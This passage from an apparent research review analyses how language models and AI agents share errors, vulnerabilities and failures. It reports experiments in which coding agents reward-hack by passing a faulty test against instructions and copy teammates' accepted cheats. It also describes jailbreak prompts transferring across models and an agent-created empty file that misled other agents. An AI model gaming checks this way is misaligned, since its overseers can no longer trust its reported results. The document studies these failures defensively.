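Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each model's signed error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the models' signed errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with an average of 0.77.

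The models may have read some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly with more than 95 percent confidence. Without those questions, the average was 0.78, so obvious leaks do not explain the result.

A bigger problem is that each model's error is the outcome minus its forecast, so both errors include the same outcome. If two models always answer 50 percent, both have an error of +0.5 when the event happens and −0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly. Even independent guesses have strongly correlated errors. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick numbers at random with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has variance 0.25 and each forecast has variance 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86.

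An average correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the problem. In Spiro's data, all three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, a shared bias that a correlation would miss.

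Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, corrected for a similar effect. They asked 15 models 529 estimation questions and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which alone would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed this pattern, the correlation between two models' average errors fell from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.69.

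Question difficulty explains this result less easily than it explains shared failures on a multiple-choice test. Harder questions make estimates less accurate, but difficulty alone does not push the errors in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked the answer key and flagged 5.5 percent of questions as possible mistakes, too few to account for the correlation. They did not identify the cause. The models may have learned the same wrong figures from similar text or misread ambiguous questions in the same way. The models were small by 2026 standards, so the study's figures may not hold for leading models.

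Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered independently around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

### The objection from difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programs also applies to models. Some questions are hard for every model, and that alone makes failures coincide. The correlation in the two-model example, ρ = 0.5, would also appear if 69 percent of all models wrongly answered each question in a quarter of the set, 4 percent wrongly answered each of the rest, and the models failed independently on each question.

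How often two models give the same wrong answer when both err is less open to this objection, because a question's difficulty does not determine which wrong answer a model chooses. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and even unrelated models tend to choose a very plausible one.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested the objection on the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and used these to predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly. They then correlated the residuals, the differences between the actual results and these predictions. The correlations were much smaller than in the earlier studies, and some became slightly negative.

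In an earlier preliminary check, however, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain why more capable models were more alike. They and Jo and colleagues could both be right, because the check addresses the rise in similarity with capability, while Jo and colleagues' result concerns the overall level of similarity.

In the August 2026 working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analysed 27,842 questions and concluded that shared difficulty could account for most of the joint failures. The median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These are two different statistics, so the drop between them does not measure how much of the joint failure difficulty explains.

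Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real blind spots, because nobody has an independent measure of difficulty and researchers estimate it from the models' own answers. Suppose they test ten copies of one model. On each question, the copies are either all right or all wrong, so the researchers estimate that every question is either trivial or impossible. Predictions based on these estimates match the results exactly, so no correlation remains after the adjustment, even though the ten copies share every error.

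The same thing happens in a milder form with models that differ. A standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the residuals add up to about zero across the models, so if one model does better than predicted on a question, others must do worse. The average correlation between residuals must therefore be slightly negative. For m models with equally variable residuals, it is −1/(m − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 models, whether or not they all share a blind spot. A median over selected pairs can differ from this average, and Zinner had enough shared questions for only about 4 percent of the possible pairs. Even so, the method would give a value of roughly zero with or without a shared blind spot.

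The method can still detect models that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to only OpenAI's models, the residuals looked uncorrelated. As they added models from other developers, correlations among OpenAI's models appeared, because the estimates of difficulty no longer depended on OpenAI's models alone. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they found two clusters of models that matched common developers and model families better than strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that some of the similarity on the leaderboard is real, but they could not tell whether the same is true for Helm, whose models are less varied.

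They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors. The data alone therefore cannot determine how much of the overlap is due to the models, so an analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as difficulty.

Zinner's figures are striking, but the paper deserves limited weight. The research site Future Shock published it, with a "Beacon Bot" as second author, and outsiders cannot repeat every analysis from the raw answers with the released files. Zinner acknowledges these limits. The paper also reports contrary evidence from a test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, where a small positive dependence between model families remained after the adjustment (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093).

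Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoided much of the problem by comparing pairs of models on the same questions. For each pair, they used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often the two would choose the same wrong answer by chance, given that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. They then measured how similarly the two models write, using their replies to 100 unrelated prompts. Texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They used this saving to measure similarity, after subtracting the part that came only from length and letter frequencies.

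Among 38 models, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and the replies' similarity in meaning. Question difficulty does not explain it well, because every pair answered the same questions.

If a hospital's main and backup models misread the same scan, the patient is equally badly off whether the scan was hard or the models shared a defect, but the remedy differs. A different model might catch a mistake caused by a shared defect, while a scan that every model misreads needs a human or a second test.

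### What could make models alike

A shared developer is the easiest cause of shared errors to check. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. A shared architecture, or basic design, added 7.6 points.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true. They used two statistical methods to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Their results and Chen's give these average correlations between errors:

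| Test | Same family of models | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families. Sharing a developer therefore adds some correlation, but most of it remains when models come from different developers.

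A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint errors, either, because joint errors also depend on how often each model errs. With Gorbett and colleagues' first method, both models accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in pairs from different families and 9.8 percent in pairs from the same family. With the second method, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. By the formula for ρ, if each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the models in the pair with the lower ρ are also slightly less accurate, each accepting 21.3 percent, nearly half of that reduction disappears.

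Models from different companies can also be connected without customers knowing it. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Whatever the explanation, a customer who kept one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing.

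Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of the similarity between different developers' models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of training text contain many factual errors and that models have repeated such errors. If two developers collect the same web pages, their models can learn the same mistakes, but this doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from shared data. Spiro offers a hint that human text is the source. In forecasts made before ChatGPT launched, humans' average bias varied by topic in much the same way as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison used only five topics, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

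Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained text predictor to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, could increase or reduce the errors that models share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that it reduces some errors learned from text, such as common misconceptions. Yet Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose more strongly with capability among those trained to follow instructions. Similar post-training might make models more alike, but the study did not test this by varying only the post-training. Goel and colleagues also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse, which suggests that architecture is not the main cause of the similarity.

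The remaining candidate is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones, so many models may have the same teacher. The best experiments on distillation examine vulnerabilities rather than ordinary errors.

### When an attacker chooses the input

All the correlations so far come from questions that researchers chose without trying to make the models fail. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failure and keeps using them.

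Suppose ten models each fail on 1 input in 100, independently, except that one input in a million makes all ten fail. The common-shock formula gives a failure correlation of about 0.0001, and a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99 percent chance of missing the shared weakness. An attacker who finds that input can still make all ten models fail every time, even though it has almost no effect on an average over ordinary inputs.

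Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how models inherit such weaknesses. They started with 25 sets of training data and three separate training runs on each. They then gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 small models. For about 3,200 prompts designed to defeat the safety training, they measured how often each prompt worked on each model. The success rates correlated as follows:

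| What two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training run | 0.98 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.81 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.78 |

Two products built on one base model are therefore likely to have nearly the same weaknesses, even if their makers do the safety training separately. Once the training runs were separate, changing the data made little further difference. This counts against data being the main cause, though some of the data sets drew on the same sources. Possible explanations for the remaining 0.78 include the difficulty effect, since some prompts were stronger than others, and the fact that all the models had the same kind of safety training.

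The lower correlations also make the protection look greater than it is. Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a separate run with different data, where they still worked 92 percent as often. The single most effective attack usually changed from one run to the next, but an attacker with a list of effective prompts would still succeed nearly as often.

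### What a shared teacher passes on

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure better suited to attackers. It is the smallest number of different inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models. If one input defeats three of five models and another defeats the remaining two, the number for the whole pool is two. It would be one if a single input defeated all five, and five if each model needed its own. (The researchers divide by the size of the pool, so that they can compare pools.)

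Finding the true minimum is impractical for large models, so the researchers estimated it with a search. The estimate may be too high but not too low, because a better search might find inputs that work on more models at once.

The researchers began with small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Defeating a pool of programs with varied designs and training took more inputs than defeating a pool of near copies. The researchers then took 20 varied programs and trained them further on labels from a single teacher. This made the programs' weaknesses overlap more, so defeating 85 percent of the pool took substantially fewer inputs, even though each program by itself was about as easy to defeat as before.

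With language models, the researchers trained each pool first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. These are the average numbers of inputs needed to defeat every model in the pool:

| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

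The numbers fell at every step, but this does not prove that the models acquired the same weaknesses, because further training can also make each model easier to defeat separately. Suppose each input has the same chance of defeating each of eight models, and the results are unrelated. If that chance rises from 43 to 53 percent, the average number of inputs needed to defeat all eight falls from 5.4 to 4.1, even though the models' weaknesses overlap no more than before.

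A third pool, of ten small models, offers some evidence that overlap did increase. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the collective measure fell by 15 percent, while their average resistance to separate attacks fell by only 5.3 percent. The digit experiment is clearer evidence of increased overlap, because individual resistance hardly changed there.

The main comparisons are between each pool and its own earlier state. They include no matching pool in which each model learned from a different teacher, so they cannot show whether the harm comes from sharing a teacher or from any further training of this kind. If sharing is the cause, the number of inputs should fall further when all the models have one teacher than when each has its own.

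## What similar AI agents do when they interact

An agent's mistake changes what other agents see when they trade in the same market or build on each other's work, but not when they answer separate questions. A trading agent that sells too cheaply lowers the price every other trader sees next, and a coding agent that cheats on a test leaves its trick where its teammates can copy it.

### Traders who share a price

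Ross and colleagues modelled a market in which the price moves each round by the average of all the traders' actions. They split each action into two parts:

a = λG + r.

G is the gap between the asset's true value and its price, and λ is how strongly the trader responds to that gap. The remainder, r, includes reactions to trends or news stories. These aren't always mistakes, since the trader may have good reasons for them.

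Suppose the true value is 120, the price is 100 and every trader has a λ of 0.25. Without remainders, the price closes a quarter of the gap each round, rising to 105, then 108.75, and so on towards 120. If half the traders have a remainder of +1 and the other half −1, the remainders cancel and the price still rises towards 120. But if a gloomy story gives every trader a remainder of −1, the price settles at 116, where the corrective push of 0.25 × 4 offsets the remainder, and it stays there even if more traders who believe the story join the market.

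Remainders that vary from round to round also do more damage in a market than in a single vote, because each round starts from the error that the last one left. The next gap is (1 − λ) times the old gap, minus the new average remainder. If the average remainder has variance V and is independent from round to round, the variance of the gap settles at

V / (λ(2 − λ)).

With λ = 0.25, this is about 2.3 times V. Adding traders reduces V, but only down to the variance floor derived earlier.

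### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues tested whether real models have correlated remainders by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each scenario, they averaged five answers from each model and subtracted the part that the gap explained. They then correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

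Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more models could not bring the variance below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce error no more than averaging about two independent ones.

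Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main source of correlation, but their evidence is thin. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. A test with so few pairs could easily miss a real effect. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and did find that those from the same company made more similar mistakes.

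The capability result is stronger, but the 21 pairs are not independent. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. Weak models may also behave more erratically, and averaging five answers leaves some of that noise. If noise makes up half the variance of each model's remainder, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Capable models could therefore look more alike simply because their answers are steadier. They may also agree because they read the trend and the analysts' views correctly, and the remainder here includes the effect of those readings.

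### Sound information and a misleading story

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The AI traders received recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value.

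As AI traders replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. These are the results when every trader was an AI:

| Model | Response to the gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

λ measures the size of a trader's order per unit of mispricing. It can exceed 1 because a separate setting determines how far orders move the price. The models that traded more aggressively against mispricing left smaller errors. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on both measures, left the largest. The traders' similar behaviour did not harm average pricing in these runs because they were all right.

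In the next experiment, every trader read the same eight comments in every round. Each comment claimed that the displayed estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told traders to use a lower one. The pricing error now rose with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AIs, it reached five to seven times the baseline error in a market of only noise traders.

The jump to 120 shows how this happened. A trader who believed the comments would value the asset at between 92 and 96, and so would sell at 100 when it should have bought. Only 68 percent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent from Haiku and 42 percent from Sonnet pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of their orders when the commentary was mixed and generic.

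Much of this harm follows from the experiment's design. The comments specified which estimate the agents should trade on, and no trader had both better information and a reason to trade against them. The experiment had no comparison in which each trader read a different false story, some too gloomy and some too hopeful, so it can't separate the effect of being misled from the effect of being misled in the same way. The model does give a good reason to expect that opposite errors would partly cancel. Each condition had only three runs, with different random starts, and the AI models were mostly small. Unlike the experiment, real markets have many assets and traders who adapt.

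Each market also contained only one model, so the experiment did not directly test mixing them. Ross and colleagues' theory suggests that mixing would help only partly. They divide the remainder into a part shared by one family of models, a part shared by all agents in the same environment, and a part specific to each agent. Mixing families lowers the correlation from the first part but not from the second. The second part includes false commentary and identical starting portfolios, because traders who start with the same cash and shares run out at about the same time. Similarly, in the Flash Crash, firms with different programs stopped trading at the same time because they were watching the same prices.

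### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price serves as their combined estimate. Begin and colleagues built one for copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each question, ten agents traded in random order for three rounds, choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one. Each saw the current price and bet only if its own confidence was higher. Winnings carried over to the next question, so agents that had been right could bet more.

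The ten-agent market was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. Other runs of the ten-agent market reached 68.0 and 70.4 percent, so trading did not improve the copies' accuracy and probably did not reduce it. Accuracy also stayed flat as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

A simple example produces nearly the same figures. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each of 70 questions correctly, and a 15 percent chance on each of 30 harder ones. One agent gets 71 right on average. A majority vote among many copies gets almost exactly 70, because the copies outvote the occasional right answer to a harder question as well as the occasional wrong answer to an easier one. The failure correlation in this example is 0.65, close to what Begin and colleagues measured.

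Most of the similarity between the agents was there before they traded, and there is little sign that watching the same price made them more alike. The correlation between Llama agents was 0.59 when they answered separately and between 0.60 and 0.70 in various markets.

Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different developers, with each agent answering separately:

| Pair | Correlation between errors |
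|---|---|
| Mistral and Mistral | 0.83 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-4 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5 | 0.61 |
| Llama and Llama | 0.59 |
| Two different models | 0.40 |

Ten agents running on ten different models, with a correlation of 0.40, are equivalent to 2.2 independent agents, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of a typical model. If five agents run on Llama and five on Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, so the average correlation rises to about 0.49 and the ten agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The questions came from a set designed around common misconceptions, which probably raised all these correlations.

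Lower correlation did not reliably produce better answers either. Giving ten Llama copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but any change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same model before and after preference optimization, a post-training stage that trains a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. This is good evidence that preference optimization makes copies of a model agree more with each other. It doesn't show that models from different companies also agree more after this training, because every pair consisted of two copies of one model.

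The agents influenced each other more through direct argument than through market prices. This made debate more accurate than the market when most agents were honest, and less accurate when most were not. With nine honest agents and one told to back the wrong answer, debate reached 74 percent accuracy and the market 67.6 percent. With one honest agent and nine told to back the wrong answer, debate fell to 44 percent and the market to about 60 percent.

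### Copying a teammate's cheat

The misled traders failed together from a common cause: they had all read the same comments. In contagion, one agent's misconduct causes another agent to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied contagion in 17 experiments whose designs were fixed and recorded in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. About four fifths of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

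Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing special code for the test's inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

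Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up traced most of this to a single line telling teams that the system accepted any code that passed the tests they could see. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

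That difference exaggerates the effect of copying. Some problems probably tempt more agents than others, so a team with a tempting problem is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again. Just 4 percent cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 33 percent when it was empty, even though another of Vaid's experiments found that seeing honest code fail makes cheating more common. The teams with only honest work probably had problems that tempted hardly anyone.

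Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the record. Each agent was a new session of the same model, and every version of the record went with the same problems, so these comparisons work like a randomised trial. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, with the share of agents that cheated in each situation:

| First situation | Second situation | First | Second | Who set the difference |
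|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat in a live team's record | Only honest work | 94% | 4% | The agents |
| One accepted cheat in a planted record | No cheat | 96% | 44% | Vaid |
| Accepted cheat in a planted record | Same cheat, acceptance later reversed | 96% | 68% | Vaid |
| Six honest teammates whose code failed | Empty record | 14% | 0% | Vaid |
| Cheating neighbour in a network | No cheating neighbour | 44% | 2% | Mostly the agents |
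| Network with silent honest agents | Network with warnings | 30% | 12% | Vaid |

One accepted cheat raised this model's cheating rate by 52 percentage points. For the older gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 percent.

Agents that see a cheat in the record may copy it because it suggests that cheating is allowed or because it shows them how to cheat. Both explanations seem partly right. Agents copied identical code more often when the record showed it as accepted, so the label clearly mattered, but many copied it even without that label. When an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Even an anonymous snippet of working code raised the cheating rate among single agents from 7 to 20 percent.

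The habit also carried over within a conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

### Networks of 256 agents

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 could do either. Vaid set how each network was wired and whether its honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

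In networks without warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Vaid placed the first cheater but did not otherwise assign which agents had a cheating neighbour, so this gap has the same weakness as the 94 percent figure.

In the first round, only six agents, about 3 percent of the free agents, could have seen the planted cheater's code, yet 11 percent cheated. Most of the early cheating must therefore have had another cause. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran the experiment with failing teammates to find out why. Seeing six honest attempts fail made agents more likely to cheat, while being in a large team made no difference. The faulty test was therefore a shared cause of cheating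 throughout the network, and copying added to it.

The spread of cheating can still be compared with the cascades described earlier, which grow when each failure causes more than one other. Each cheater had six neighbours, about 4.5 of whom were free to cheat. If 44 percent of those did, each cheater would lead to about two more in the next round. Cheating actually grew more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 per round, partly because cheaters shared neighbours.

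Similarity matters because every agent in the networks had the same weakness. In 84 trials, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different developer. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time. If half the free agents had run on a model like that, each cheater would have led to about one more cheater instead of two, which is the threshold for cheating to keep spreading. Vaid did not test mixed networks. Which models resist may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

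Within Vaid's own networks, whether agents cheated clearly depended on the task. No agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at a second problem, which, judging by the agent counts, was given to four of the 12 networks. The results on warnings and spread therefore come from the other eight networks, a much smaller sample than thousands of independent agents would be.

Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a platform automatically added accepted proofs, including fraudulent ones, to a library that other agents consulted. Outside controlled experiments, though, it is hard to tell whether agents copied the cheating or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found one another's exploits on a message board,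 but notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

### Errors that pass down a chain

Agents can also pass on accidental errors. Many systems arrange agents in a chain, where each works from the previous one's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output.

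In one example, an error planted in the first agent's output changes a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3 percent rise from the false figure, the third attributes the rise to supply chains, and the fourth approves the result as well reasoned. A separate model that checked each stage without access to the filings flagged 72 percent of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 51 percent in the final report.

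Without checks, about 61 percent of the errors survived to the end. Checking after every agent and passing corrections to the next reduced this to 16 percent. A single check at the end left 58 percent, but this comparison is unfair to late checking because the final check could only detect errors, not correct them. The checks also compared numbers with a known correct answer, which most real chains don't have.

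Chains can also weaken errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models in which every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. Of the tracked claims, later agents corrected 35 percent, left 21 percent wrong and made 7 percent worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, partly because agents also deleted or spoiled correct claims.

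The fall in the score is less impressive than it looks. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, and LLaMA might have scored better in any position. In separate runs with other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first. That difference of about 0.09 is a fairer estimate of the benefit of going later, and it is a little over half the size of the original fall.

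The two studies differ in what later agents could see. Singh and Pawar's reviewer had only the altered text, while Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question. But agents may miss an error even when they have the information to catch it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, 90 percent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

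*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of shared and local errors in six ways of organising agents, each tested with three models from the Qwen family. When all the agents received a factual error in their input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents still had the correct information and could often outvote or correct it.

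These averages can hide the effect of a local error at a critical point. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

One agent's error can also spread to others. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together using shared files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. A Claude agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents shared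 the error even though they ran on models from different companies, because they all trusted the same file.

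## What reduces correlated failure and what it costs

Every safeguard protects against some causes of joint failure but not others, and a few make another cause worse. For example, a model from another company would not have helped the agents that spent four days looking for a contact list that didn't exist, but a rule that agents must open a file before citing it might have.

### Choosing a second model

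Buying from two providers protects a customer if one of them has an outage, but their models may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems may have in common: training data, a base model or teacher, a training procedure, surrounding tools and prompts, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. A new vendor brings a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but the training data typically still overlaps, and the customer's prompts and documents may stay the same. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, treats reviewers as independent if they are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, but a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still use the same model as the developer.

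The number of providers also says little about the number of independent opinions in a market. Let H be the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many small firms. If a share c of the variation in models' views is common to all providers, the effective number of independent views among a very large group of users is

1 / (c + (1 − c)H).

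In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' trading experiment. One provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66 and an effective number of 1.2. For business customers, H is about 0.28 and the effective number is 1.6. With countless equal providers, the effective number would be 2.1. (Kohli's figures are 2.0, 2.7 and 3.5, because Kohli assumes that 40 percent of the variation comes from each client's circumstances.) Ross and colleagues tested only seven models, so 0.48 is a rough estimate, but any sizeable c limits how far extra providers can raise the effective number.

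A customer choosing a backup model needs to count how often it and the main model fail on the same cases in the customer's own work. Suppose a hospital tests three models on 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses, and the main model gets 50 wrong. The table below shows the results for the two possible backups. Its last row assumes that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

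| | Backup B | Backup C |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the backup gets wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Cases both it and the main model get wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Errors if each model handles half the cases | 50 | 75 |
| Disagreements for a doctor to review | 40 | 110 |

If a doctor reviews every disagreement, 20 errors go undetected with C and 30 with B, but C requires 70 more reviews. If the hospital instead divides its cases between two models so that no outage can stop all its work, choosing C adds 25 errors per 1,000 cases even when both models are working. The tests of AI-written code showed a similar drawback, since the best pair of models did slightly worse than the best single model.

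The choice between B and C also depends on only the 50 cases the main model got wrong, so a difference of 30 to 20 could be luck. A more accurate main model would make fewer errors, and the hospital would need many more cases to collect enough of them to compare. It would also have to repeat the test whenever a developer released a new version, because models trained on the same teacher's outputs can become more alike. And the hospital can learn little from past cases about inputs that an attacker might design.

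Ghanem proposes a ratio for testing whether a model that checks another model's work shares the builder's blind spots. It divides the share of the builder's flaws that the checker misses by the share it misses of flaws planted by someone else. If a checker misses 30 percent of the builder's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, which suggests shared blind spots. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence. But a high ratio may only mean that the planted flaws were easier to spot, so a tester should match them to the builder's in type and difficulty.

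A different kind of check may be more independent than a second model. Rule-based code scanners and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification don't share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. Neither can detect a mistake in the specification itself. A person can, but Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it.

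### Buffers and barriers

Small buffers can be enough to interrupt contagion if they are in the right places. In the random network with an average of six links per node, a threshold of 0.15 meant that each early failure led to 1.71 others. Nodes with six links contributed 0.80 of that. Raising the threshold to 0.17 for those nodes alone would cut the figure to 0.91, and a single failure could no longer set off a global cascade. Those nodes make up 16 percent of the network. Extending the increase to every node would take about six times as much buffer and reduce the figure no further.

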